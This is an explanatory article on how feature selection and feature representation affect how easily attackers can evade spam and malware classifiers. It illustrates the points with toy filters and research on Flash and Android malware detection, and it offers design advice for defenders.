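# Feature selection and feature representation in classifiers built to resist evasion

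## Features, detectors and evasion attacks

Spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors are often classifiers, which are programs that label objects as benign or malicious using a rule that a learning algorithm derived from labelled examples. A classifier's input is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the object, such as whether an email contains a certain word or how large a file is. Designers choose which features to compute, and they usually drop many of them before deploying the detector, because using fewer features makes a classifier faster and often more accurate.

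Unlike most machine learning systems, security classifiers face people who try to exploit the designer's choice of features. An *evasion attack* is a change that an attacker makes to a malicious object after training so that the classifier labels it benign, while the object keeps its malicious function. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The difficulty of evasion depends a good deal on which features the designer measured and which of those were kept. Researchers disagree about whether removing features helps or hinders the attacker.

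### From an email to a label

Suppose a toy spam filter checks for six words chosen by its designer, and it receives an email that reads "Hello, cheap watches, guaranteed profit". The *feature extractor*, the procedure that turns an object into numbers, produces a vector of six numbers, with a 1 for each listed word that occurs in the email and a 0 for each that does not. The vector does not record word order, layout or any word outside the list. Researchers call this a bag-of-words scheme, and according to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020), real filters such as SpamAssassin and SpamBayes rely on it.

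Suppose training drops "hello", which appears as often in legitimate mail as in spam, and gives each of the other five words a weight. Positive weights count towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign".

| Word | Value in this email | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| profit | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| watches | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| meeting | 0 | −2 | 0 |
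| thanks | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| hello | 1 | dropped | none |

The filter adds up the contributions and a constant, here −1.5, to get a score g(x), where x is the vector. For this email, g(x) = 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. The filter labels an email malicious if its score is zero or more and benign otherwise, so it flags this one. A classifier that multiplies features by weights and adds up the results is linear. Neural networks and other non-linear classifiers compute g(x) in more complicated ways, but they still typically assign the label by comparing a continuous score with a threshold, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

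### Representation and selection

The toy filter involved two decisions, which Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) call *feature representation* and *feature selection* in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*. The feature representation is the full set of features the designer considered, whether or not each one matters. In the toy filter, it is the six words. Feature selection then uses the training data to keep the relevant features and discard the rest, which here means keeping five words and dropping "hello". Selection can only remove features, so if the designer never thought to check for "guaranteed", no selection method will add it.

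The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues use "reduced feature representation" for the subset left after selection, while Biggio and colleagues use "feature representation" for the mapping from real objects to numbers. Bao and colleagues' usage is more helpful for security because it separates two decisions that an attacker can exploit in different ways.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003), a survey of the methods, gives three reasons to discard features: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictions, and a better understanding of the data. Predictions improve because discarding features reduces overfitting. Given many features and few examples, a learning algorithm will find patterns that are accidents of the sample. If "Tuesday" occurs in four spam messages of a small training set and in no legitimate ones, the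 classifier will give the word a positive weight that is useless on next week's mail. Speed matters because a filter has to process mail as fast as it arrives, and text produces very long feature lists. The survey mentions vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, which designers may prune to about 15,000 by removing the rarest and most common words. A person can also read a short list of weights, which makes the data easier to understand.

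Designers discard some features because they are irrelevant, such as "hello" in a spam filter, and others because they are redundant. If "money" is already on the list, "cash" may add little, even though it is a good sign of spam on its own. Guyon and Elisseeff note that the best subset for prediction may leave out many relevant features because they are redundant.

Selection methods fall into three families.

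*Filter methods* score each feature from the data, without training the classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik) uses the absolute difference between a feature's frequency in malicious samples and its frequency in benign ones. A word found in 30% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail would score 0.28, and a word found in 40% of both would score zero. A common alternative is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the class. Ranking takes little computation, but because it scores features one at a time, it can select many near-duplicates.

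*Wrapper methods* train the classifier on different subsets of features and compare the results on held-out data. Forward selection starts from an empty list and adds the feature that helps most at each step. Backward elimination starts from the full list and removes the feature that matters least at each step. Wrappers account for how features work together, but they require a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate features, the first step of forward selection alone requires training 1,000 classifiers.

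*Embedded methods* select during training. The best known is Lasso, which chooses the weights w to minimise

C(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where C(w) is the error on the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every unit of weight now costs something, so a feature that does not reduce the error enough to pay its way ends up with a weight of zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features. A penalty on the squares of the weights (L2, where Lasso's is L1) also discourages large weights but does not force any of them to zero, and it tends to share weight out among features that rise and fall together.

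In their standard form, all three families optimise accuracy or a proxy for it. As Zhang and colleagues observe, these methods do not account for what an attacker might do to the resulting classifier.

### Three ways a property can go unused

An *unmeasured property* is one that no candidate feature records. Bao and colleagues give the example of a spammer who writes "prof1t" for "profit". The feature for "profit" falls from 1 to 0 and no feature records the new string, so the evidence is missing from the vector. Retraining on the same representation cannot restore it, so someone has to extend the feature extractor. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describes the same tactic on a larger scale. In 2005 spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached image, where filters that analysed text could not read it. Defenders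 responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in images, and spammers then blurred their images with random noise.

A *discarded feature* leaves the defender better off. The extractor can still compute it and the training data already contain its values, so the designer can restore it by running selection again. Bao and colleagues think that, if the training data are reasonable, an attacker probably gains little from the removed features. Li and Vorobeychik hold that selection can enable evasion, especially where an attacker can replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose (feature substitution). Bao and colleagues' view seems to fit irrelevant features better than redundant ones. A spammer gains nothing by adding an irrelevant word such as "hello", but if selection has removed "cash" as redundant, the spammer can write it instead of "money"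 with about the same effect on readers.

A feature can also survive selection and carry almost no weight, like "thanks" in the toy filter. When Bao and colleagues trained classifiers with the L1 penalty in the TensorFlow library, the unneeded weights came out very small instead of zero, so the researchers had to pick a cutoff below which a weight would count as zero (0.01 for two of their data sets, 0.1 for the third). The line between a discarded feature and a barely used one therefore depends partly on the choice of cutoff, and a count of the features in a classifier can overstate how many of them noticeably affect its decisions.

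Still, a feature with a tiny weight can change an email's label. In the toy filter, an email whose only listed word is "profit" scores 0, which counts as spam. Adding "thanks" lowers the score to −0.01, so the email passes. Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that, for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given feature can ever change a label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A small weight on a numerical feature can also have a large effect. If the feature is a file's size in bytes, for example, an attacker can move the score a long way by adding a great many bytes.

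### The attacker's problem

Start with a malicious sample x that the classifier flags. The attacker wants a changed version, x′, that the classifier calls benign, and wants to change as little as possible. In symbols:

minimise c(x′, x) over all x′, subject to g(x′) < 0

Here c(x′, x) is the cost of turning the original into the changed version. For yes-or-no features, the usual cost is the Hamming distance, the number of features whose values differ. In spam filtering, this is roughly the number of words the spammer has to insert, remove or disguise.

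The toy email scores 3, so the spammer must lower the score by more than 3. No single change lowers it by more than 2. Writing "che4p" for "cheap" and adding the word "meeting" lowers the score by 4, to −1, which gets the email through. Disguising "cheap" and "watches" instead would lower it only to 0, which the filter still flags. The minimum number of changes is therefore 2. The average of this minimum over all malicious samples is the *hardness of evasion*, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure a classifier's security.

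Counting changes treats them all alike. Lowd and Meek, who posed an early version of the problem, allowed a separate price for each feature:

c(x′, x) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

They reasoned that the spammer starts from the email with the best sales pitch and that every change weakens it. Removing the product's name would weaken it more than removing most other words, so its coefficient aᵢ should be higher. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives the plain count again. For numerical features, Zhang and colleagues recommend the sum of absolute changes when an attacker finds it easier to alter a few features a lot, and the Euclidean distance when he would rather alter many slightly.

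All of these costs are stand-ins for whether the changed object still works, which is harder to formalize. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows how poorly the size of a change can predict this. An attacker can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, which is a large change by any distance measure but harmless to the malware, while deleting a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF may break it. Features also depend on one another. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, so an attacker cannot add the object and shrink the file in the same edit. The paper therefore distinguishes a *feature-space attack*, which simulates evasion by editing the feature values directly, from a *realizable attack*, which edits the actual file and preserves its malicious function. Simulations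 are far easier to run, and most methods for hardening classifiers depend on them. They can be made more realistic by accounting for one-way features, which an attacker can easily change in one direction but not back, and conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malware.

### What the attacker knows

Solving the problem above requires the score function g. An attacker with *full knowledge* knows g, the list of features and the trained weights. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a defender the worst case. With *limited knowledge*, in the version that Biggio and colleagues study, the attacker knows the feature representation and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. He collects similar emails, trains a substitute classifier on them, and attacks the substitute.

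The substitute's boundary will not lie exactly where the real one does, so an email that only just passes the substitute may well fail against the real filter. For this reason Biggio and colleagues turn the problem round. Their attacker fixes a budget of changes and pushes the substitute's score as low as the budget allows:

minimise ĝ(x′) over all x′, subject to c(x′, x) ≤ c_max

where ĝ is the substitute's score and c_max the budget. If the spammer's substitute happened to match the toy filter, then with a budget of two he would disguise "cheap" and add "meeting", for a score of −1, in preference to disguising "cheap" and "profit", which reaches only −0.5. By raising the budget step by step, a tester can see how quickly detection falls off. Better knowledge makes the attacker's estimate of the score more reliable, and so, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) notes of Android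 malware, evasion takes fewer changes.

An attacker may also learn by submitting samples and watching which ones pass, as in the setting Lowd and Meek study. Li and Vorobeychik point out that each query requires sending a real batch of emails, and they limit the number their attacker can make. Even this "black-box" attacker has to know something about the features. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that records how a program behaves when it runs. Inserting code that never executes does not change that detector's score, and an attacker who does not know which kind of detector he faces could waste all his effort inserting such code.

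### Comparing detectors fairly

Two numbers describe how a detector performs. The *detection rate* (also called sensitivity or the true positive rate) is the share of malicious samples that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign samples that it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold changes both rates, and also how hard the detector is to evade. If the toy filter flags everything that scores −2 or more, instead of 0 or more, the spammer needs three changes instead of two. The filter is no better at telling spam from honest mail, and it now also flags any email that contains none of the five words, because such an email scores −1.5.

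To compare detectors, researchers first fix the false positive rate. They set each detector's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of benign samples, and then measure detection rates with and without an attack. The false positive rate has to be low because benign objects usually far outnumber malicious ones. If one file in a thousand is malicious and a company scans 100,000 files, a false positive rate of 1% produces 999 false alarms and at most 100 real detections. A rate of 10% would produce 9,990 false alarms. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

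Zhang and colleagues report detection at a 1% false positive rate. They say that fixing the rate makes comparisons under attack fair, because classifiers with higher false positive rates may be easier to evade. For any single classifier, though, a threshold that allows more false positives makes evasion harder, as the toy filter shows. In either case, a difference in false positive rates could be mistaken for a difference in security.

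## Drawing up the list of candidate features

The feature representation limits how well any detector can perform. If a working piece of malware and a benign file produce the same feature vector, they get the same score and label, however good the learning algorithm is. Using too few features can cause this problem, but using more than the task needs risks adding some that an attacker can change without impairing the attack.

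### When malware and benign files share a vector

Suppose a designer has 1,000 benign test files, and 40 of them produce the same feature vector, v. An attacker then alters his malware so that it also produces v and still works. If the detector labels v benign, it misses all of the altered malware. If it labels v malicious, it also flags the 40 benign files, and its false positive rate is at least 4%. Moving the threshold does not help, since everything with vector v has the same score. Flagging at random does not help much either, since flagging a random quarter of the objects with vector v would catch only a quarter of the altered malware and add one percentage point to the false positive rate.

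The usual response to evasion is adversarial training, in which the designer adds altered malware to the training data with the correct label and retrains the detector. If the altered malware has the same feature vector v as some benign files, this only gives the learning algorithm contradictory examples. Suppose the training data contain 40 benign files and 20 pieces of malware with vector v. Classifying v as benign produces fewer errors, so the detector still misses the malware. With 100 pieces of malware, classifying v as malicious produces fewer errors, and the 40 benign files become false alarms. To eliminate both errors, the designer needs to add a feature on which the malware and the benign files differ.

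Exact matches are the extreme case. Altered malware can also end up among benign files without coinciding with any of them, and then retraining may repair some of the damage. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, give a formula for how much. Let E(f) be the share of objects that classifier f gets wrong before the attack, and Eₐ(f) the share it gets wrong afterwards. Let f\* be the best possible classifier for the original data and f′ the best possible one for the data after the attack. Then

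Eₐ(f\*) − E(f\*) = [Eₐ(f′) − E(f\*)] + [Eₐ(f\*) − Eₐ(f′)]

The first bracket is the *feature vulnerability*, the extra error that remains after perfect retraining. The second is the *learning vulnerability*, which retraining can remove. If an attack raises the error from 2% to 30%, and perfect retraining would bring it down to 12%, then 10 of the 28 added percentage points come from the features and 18 from the learning algorithm.

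Learning vulnerability arises from blind spots, regions of the feature space that contain little or no training data. If the classifier happens to label one of these regions benign, an attacker can move malware there. Retraining on such malware should fix the problem, because no benign files occupy the region. Feature vulnerability arises from mimicry, where the malware moves to a region that benign files already occupy.

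### The Flash malware study

Maiorca and colleagues built FlashBuster to see which kind of vulnerability a real detector had. It looks for malware in files made for Adobe Flash, a format once common for animations and games on web pages. Its extractor counts 14 kinds of structural element, such as frames, sounds and fonts. It also counts uses of 4,724 classes and methods from the official specification of ActionScript, Flash's scripting language, for a total of 4,738 candidate features. The researchers capped every count at 10 and kept the 50 features whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign files, after finding that keeping fewer hurt performance.

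They trained on a random half of 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files, tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. Without an attack, the best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It detected more than 80% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and more than 98% at 2%. A non-linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a curved boundary, did about as well. A linear SVM did poorly at false positive rates below 2%.

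The attack worked in feature space and only added content, because removing a single frame or script can break a Flash file. Given a budget of k additions, it raised the counts that lowered the classifier's score fastest. Maiorca and colleagues made a few working files by hand to show that such additions are possible, but they did not automate this step. The attacker had full knowledge of the SVMs, but attacked the random forest by using a substitute SVM trained on the same data.

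At a false positive rate of 5%, 100 additions were enough to evade the SVMs completely, but the random forest still detected 40% of the altered malware. It must have detected more than 98% of the unaltered malware, since detection can only rise as the designer accepts more false positives. The researchers warn against concluding from the 40% that random forests are safer, because the substitute may have approximated the forest poorly.

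They then retrained. For each training set they altered 1,000 malicious samples with 50, 100 and 150 additions and put the resulting 3,000 samples back in. When they attacked the retrained classifiers, detection had improved only a little. Their explanation is mimicry, and they tried to measure it with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC = ∫ √(p_b(x) · p_m(x)) dx

where p_b and p_m are the distributions of benign and malicious vectors. The coefficient is 0 if the distributions do not overlap and 1 if they are identical, and half of it is an upper bound on the error of the best possible classifier. This is how much that bound rose when the researchers attacked the non-linear SVM:

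| Additions | Attack on the original SVM | Attack on the retrained SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

The attack moved malware closer to the benign files, and closer still when the classifier had been retrained. Retraining plausibly closed some blind spots, so the attack moved malware toward the benign files instead.

Additions alone could make a malicious file's features match those of a benign file because, according to Maiorca and colleagues, none of the features was much more frequent in malware than in benign files. An attacker who can only add content can turn a malicious vector x into a benign vector b exactly when xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i. If the malware exceeded every benign file on even one feature, an exact match would be impossible. The cap of 10 on feature values may have hidden some features of this kind, since a file with 400 calls to a memory-reading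 method gets the same value as a file with 10. The researchers introduced the cap partly to limit how far an attacker could raise a feature's value, and they report that higher caps made no significant difference to classification performance.

Their evidence for mimicry does not fully support their conclusion that the features are intrinsically vulnerable. They computed the coefficient by treating both groups as Gaussian clouds of the same shape and spread, so it reflects only the distance between the two averages and does not show whether any malicious vector coincides with a benign one. They also found that adding altered malware to the training data barely hurt performance on ordinary files, and inferred that the altered malware was still considerably different from benign files. If so, a classifier trained with a better method might have caught more of it.

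The classifiers used only 50 features and left out the other 4,688. The experiment therefore shows that those 50 were easy to imitate, but it doesn't establish whether the whole representation was. A designer in this position should try restoring discarded features before writing a new extractor.

Retraining on altered samples did help against malware whose authors were not targeting FlashBuster. In a separate test, Maiorca and colleagues trained on malware from before 2016 and tested on 787 malicious files from 2016. The non-linear SVM detected 69.5% of them without this retraining and 85.1% with it. Because all the benign files were in the training set, the test could not show whether retraining also increased false positives.

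### Strings outside the vocabulary

FlashBuster's list of classes and methods comes from a published specification, so it does not depend on which files the designer collected. Many detectors have no such list. On Android, a widely used extractor called DREBIN turns an app into a set of text strings, including the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. The designer picks a vocabulary from the strings in the training data, and each app's vector records which vocabulary strings the app contains. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that two apps get the same vector if they differ only in strings outside the vocabulary.

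In a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not occurred in the training year. A vocabulary of 10,000 strings, the usual size in recent work, contained a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Selection therefore removed most of an app's strings even before new ones appeared. Many of the missing strings may be harmless names that developers made up, so these figures don't measure how much evidence was lost. But a malware author who moves to a new web address also produces a string that the detector has no feature for.

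Designers have a few ways to represent strings that were not on the original list. Hashing assigns every string to one of a fixed number of bins, but unrelated strings can land in the same bin, so different inputs can still end up with identical vectors. Abstraction replaces a specific string with a broader category, such as replacing a function's name with the software package it belongs to. This works for function names, but web addresses lack the known structure that abstraction requires.

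Herzog and colleagues instead use a language model that converts any string into a list of numbers, so the classifier can use strings that were not in the training data. Over a 30-month test period, none of five families of attack evaded their detector, MalSets, and it was the only detector in their comparison to combine that result with top performance. All of these attacks added content to apps; the researchers did not consider removal or obfuscation. MalSets also combines evidence in a way that prevents additions from lowering the score, so its results do not isolate the benefit of an open vocabulary. *REPLICANT* (2026) covers more combinations, with ten attacks, seven classifiers and three feature spaces, and allows the attacker's substitute model to use different features from the target, but its main aim is to compare attack strategies.

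### The cost of an unnecessary feature

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, argue that measuring as much as possible is a mistake, because a single unnecessary feature can destroy a classifier's robustness.

They compare the classifier with an *oracle*, an ideal judge that always gives the correct label. For spam, the oracle could be a human reader. For malicious PDFs, it could be a virtual machine that opens the file and records what happens, which is accurate but too slow for everyday use. A feature is unnecessary if the classifier uses it and the oracle does not. This differs from statistical irrelevance, because an unnecessary feature may predict the label very well.

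Wang and colleagues call a classifier *strong-robust* if it almost always gives the same label to two objects that the oracle labels alike and that lie close together in the oracle's features. They assume that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that objects close enough together in its own features get the same label, with exceptions of probability zero. Their central theorem then states that the classifier is strong-robust if and only if

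d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁

where d₂ is the distance between two objects in the oracle's features, d₁ is the distance in the classifier's, and δ₁ and δ₂ are small constants. An unnecessary feature breaks the implication. Two objects can be identical in everything the oracle considers and still lie far apart in the extra feature.

Take a toy PDF detector with the score

g = a − 0.01b

where a measures evidence of an exploit and b is the number of lines of comments in the file. The detector flags a file if g is zero or more. Comments do nothing when someone opens the file, so the oracle ignores b, but suppose benign files in the training data tended to have more of them. A malicious file with a = 3 and no comments scores 3. By adding 301 lines of comments, the attacker brings the score down to −0.01, and the exploit works exactly as before.

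Wang and colleagues work out what happens when the classifier's features differ from the oracle's:

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | No | No |
| All of the oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| Some of the oracle's and no others | Yes | No |

The "No" entries for robustness are overstated. The proof requires distant objects to get different labels, but continuity guarantees only that nearby objects get the same label. Wang and colleagues themselves mention that a classifier that gives every object the same label is strong-robust, though useless. This is a counterexample, because the classifier would stay strong-robust even if its extractor computed a hundred unnecessary features.

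An unnecessary feature does damage only if the classifier gives it some weight and the attacker can change it enough. In the toy detector, b has no upper limit, so a weight of 0.01 was enough. If b recorded only whether the file had comments, adding them would lower the score by 0.01 and let through only malware that was already within 0.01 of the threshold. But with 400 such yes-or-no features, the attacker could lower the score by 4.

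The last row of the table may also look odd after the Flash study, since it describes a classifier that is robust despite missing features it needs. This is possible because Wang and colleagues' definition of robustness covers only changes that are small in the oracle's features. An attacker who switches to a different way of doing harm may have made a large change, but his malware still evades the detector. A detector can therefore meet the definition and still fail because it lacks a feature.

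Ordinary testing will not reveal that a feature is unnecessary, because the feature may well improve accuracy until someone exploits it. The paper gives the example of a spammer who adds words in a font too small for a human to read. It also describes an attack that evaded two PDF malware classifiers every time. It attributes this to superficial features, such as whether a PDF has a long comment section, but does not test that explanation by removing them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) later made the related argument that as long as some features are useful for prediction but not robust, classifiers will remain vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages their use.

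### Auditing the list

A good candidate feature, then, records something that the attacker needs in order to do harm. Maiorca and colleagues recommend evaluating the vulnerability of features in advance, and a designer can begin before training anything:

1. List the malicious effects, meaning what the object has to achieve for the attacker.
2. Under each effect, list the known ways to achieve it, including ways that do not occur in the training data. File format specifications and reports of past attacks are good places to look.
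3. Beside each way, name the candidate feature that records it. Check this by running the extractor on a working object that uses the method and on a copy without it. If the vectors are the same, the list has a gap.
4. Look for benign objects that do the same thing. If there are many, the feature will not separate the classes by itself and needs a companion.
5. Go through the features that are still unassigned and ask how cheaply an attacker could change each one.

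Applied to FlashBuster's full list, the first four steps might produce the following:

| Malicious effect | Known way | Candidate feature | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate memory | The built-in ByteArray class and methods such as readByte | Number of uses of each | What the code does with the bytes |
| Run further code | The built-in loadBytes method | Number of uses | The code that it loads |
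| Communicate with the surrounding web page | The built-in ExternalInterface class | Number of uses | The content of the messages |

The third step should include attempts at disguise. Maiorca and colleagues describe a malicious file whose code manipulates bytes through its own class, IG, a name that no feature records. The ByteArray feature still detects the class, because IG inherits from ByteArray and both names appear in the compiled code. In the toy spam filter, by contrast, "prof1t" would fail this check.

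The fifth step would flag most of FlashBuster's 14 structural counts. Maiorca and colleagues included them because malware tends to lack elaborate multimedia content and often displays little more than a rectangle or a blank background. But malware does not need to look plain, and an attacker can easily add frames and sounds. The designer can keep the counts that reduce false alarms, but should not let them outweigh evidence of an actual exploit.

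Once the table is complete, the designer can alter some malware in the ways it lists and count how many benign files have the same feature vector as the altered malware. As in the example of the 40 files, that count gives the lowest false positive rate at which any classifier using these features could reliably catch the altered malware. Exact matches will be rare with detailed numerical features, so a count of zero does not prove that the features are safe.

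An audit covers only the methods someone thought to list, so it needs repeating when new ones appear. It also needs repeating after feature selection. FlashBuster's full list has a feature for every class and method in the official specification, but only 50 of its 4,738 features reach the classifier. A method that passes the audit on the full list may therefore have no feature left in the finished detector.

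## Checking what discarded features let an attacker do

A designer can test how much discarding a feature helps an attacker by changing an object in a way that the feature used to record, then scoring the object again. Suppose a toy spam filter gives "money" a weight of 2, "cash" 2 and "free" 1, and flags any email that scores 1.5 or more. It flags an email that contains "money" and "free", which scores 3. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the score is still 3.

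If feature selection then discards "cash" as redundant, accuracy on ordinary test data may barely change, but the same replacement now lowers the score to 1, and the email passes. Giving "money" a higher weight would not help, because the altered email no longer contains the word. Raising the weight of "free" or lowering the threshold could flag the email, but also every legitimate email that contains "free".

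The designer could instead merge the two words into one feature, which is 1 if either occurs and has a weight of 2. Replacing one word with the other then changes nothing. A word that is on no list, such as "funds", still gets through:

| Listed and unlisted words in the email | All three features | "Cash" discarded | "Money" and "cash" merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| money, free | 3, flagged | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
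| cash, free | 3, flagged | 1, passes | 3, flagged |
| funds, free | 1, passes | 1, passes | 1, passes |

Li and Vorobeychik brought feature substitution into the theory of evasion in 2014, calling it feature cross-substitution. The problem also arises outside text. On Unix systems, the commands "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector of malicious scripts that records only the first will miss the second.

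### What a substitution costs

Models of evasion before 2014 mostly used Lowd and Meek's cost, which adds up a weight for every feature that changes. If "money" and "cash" are both features with a weight of 1, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2, because it changes two features, while deleting "money" has a cost of 1. A real spammer would prefer the replacement, because it keeps his sales pitch and the deletion ruins it.

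Li and Vorobeychik therefore give each feature i an *equivalence class* Fᵢ, the set of features that can stand in for it, and define the cost as

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min { aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ| : j in Fᵢ and x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ }

where x is the original email, x′ the altered one and aᵢ the price of feature i. For each feature, the formula takes the members of its class whose values changed, compares their new values with the feature's old value, and counts the smallest difference. A class in which nothing changed adds nothing.

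In the toy example, the spammer replaces "money" with "cash". The old value of "money" and the new value of "cash" are both 1, so their difference is 0. The old value of "cash" and the new value of "money" are both 0, so that difference is also 0, and the replacement has a cost of 0. If the spammer deletes "money" without replacing it, no member of the class has the value 1 any more, and the cost is 1.

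The choice of cost function can determine whether a security test detects the problem. With Lowd and Meek's cost, the lowest-cost way past the three-word filter is to delete "money", at a cost of 1. This is still true after selection discards "cash", so a tester would conclude that discarding it did no harm. With equivalence classes, discarding "cash" lowers the minimum cost of evasion from 1 to 0. On emails from Enron, Li and Vorobeychik found that equivalence classes greatly reduced the cost of an attack, and that larger classes reduced it further.

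The formula probably goes too far in the other direction. It assigns zero cost to every substitution, so a spammer could misspell every word in an email at no cost. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked in the published reviews whether even gullible readers would at some point stop believing such an email. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the definition of the classes should account for this, and that they also cap the attacker's total cost. But a cap on cost cannot limit substitutions that cost nothing, so the limit has to come from how the classes are defined.

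### The simulated spammer

In Li and Vorobeychik's model, each malicious email in the data is what a different attacker would send if there were no filter. Each attacker has a query budget, which limits how many queries he can make, and a cost budget, which limits how far he will depart from that email. If the best evasion he finds exceeds the cost budget, he sends the original email.

He searches with an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, which Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, set out in full. The search starts from a legitimate email and works back towards the spam:

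1. Pick a feature on which the current email differs from the ideal spam, and restore it to the spam's value. Keep the change if the filter still labels the email benign.
2. When no single restoration works, try restoring two features while altering a third. Keep the change if the email still passes.
3. Repeat until neither step makes progress.

The extended version does not undo a difference if a substitute already makes up for it, because undoing it would not lower the cost. For a linear classifier with binary features and Lowd and Meek's cost function, the original algorithm is guaranteed to find an evasion with at most twice the minimum cost. It has no such guarantee for non-linear classifiers, so a cleverer spammer might succeed where the simulated one gives up.

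### How many features to keep under attack

Li and Vorobeychik used this attacker to test what happens when a designer shortens the list. They ranked features by frequency difference, kept the top n, trained a classifier, and let the attacker alter every malicious test sample. They repeated this for many values of n on three data sets:

| Data | Training and test samples | Balance of classes | Candidate features | Features kept |
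|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 and 2,000 | Equal | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 and 289 | Five legitimate emails per spam | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | Four advertisements per other item | 200 | 5 to 200 |

This experiment covered four kinds of classifier: naive Bayes (which treats each word as independent evidence), a linear SVM, a non-linear SVM and a neural network. Two words counted as equivalent if they differed in at most two letters. The attacker could make unlimited queries.

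Without an attack, the error typically fell as the number of features, n, grew, until n reached some best value. With an attack, the error was higher and the best value of n tended to be larger. Where much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. Larger equivalence classes made evasion more damaging, as Li and Vorobeychik confirmed in 2018 with classes that allowed three and four changed letters.

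Their explanation adds a term to a standard account of error. Statisticians attribute a classifier's errors to *bias*, which comes from a rule too simple to fit the real pattern, and *variance*, which comes from overfitting. Adding features usually reduces bias and increases variance, so there is a best number in between. Li and Vorobeychik add evasion as a third source of error. Some invented figures show the effect:

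| Features kept | Error without an attack | Extra error from evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 200 | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| 400 | 9% | 5% | 14% |

The designer should keep 100 features without an attack and 200 with one. Near the lowest point of the error curve without an attack, a few extra features reduce accuracy very little, so they are worth keeping if they make evasion even slightly harder.

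This argument holds only if the third column falls as n grows. Substitution is a reason to expect that, because a kept word is more likely to have a substitute among the discarded words when the list is shorter. But a longer list also gives the attacker more features to change, and Bao and colleagues argue that selection can make evasion harder.

The experiments support a larger best number of features less clearly than the paper suggests. A NeurIPS reviewer thought that most of the plots showed no shift, and so questioned whether the third kind of error exists. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the curves are often flat near the minimum, and that in such cases they take the smallest number of features that reaches the minimum error. They added that they "do not claim universality" and pointed to a case where evasion made no difference to the choice.

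The results depend a good deal on the rule, which selects 200 features when accuracy is flat from 200 to 800. If an attack slightly raises the error near 200, the rule could select 400 instead, even though a designer who had kept 600 would have been fine in both cases. The results therefore give designers good reason to keep more than the minimum number of features when the extra ones reduce accuracy by almost nothing. They are weaker evidence for keeping more features when doing so lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

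A later study of neural networks for malware detection, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), also found that shorter feature lists mostly made evasion easier. When the network used very few, low-ranked features, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. There were exceptions when it kept the most informative features. The study gives a different explanation for the easier evasion, that each remaining feature has more influence on the result. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that some selection methods improved robustness, but against poisoning, backdoors and universal perturbations, which don't test substitution.

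### Learning on equivalence classes

Li and Vorobeychik's first remedy, equivalence-based classification, merges features in the same way as in the toy filter. The designer divides the features into classes, replaces each class with a single feature, and trains any classifier on the result. The merged feature is 1 if any member of the class is present when the features are yes-or-no, and the sum of the members when they are counts.

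A substitution within a class leaves the merged vector unchanged, so it can't fool any classifier trained on these features. This is a stronger guarantee than retraining on altered emails gives, and it requires no model of the attacker's budget or search. But it covers only substitutions within a class, so a spammer can still delete "money" or add words typical of legitimate mail.

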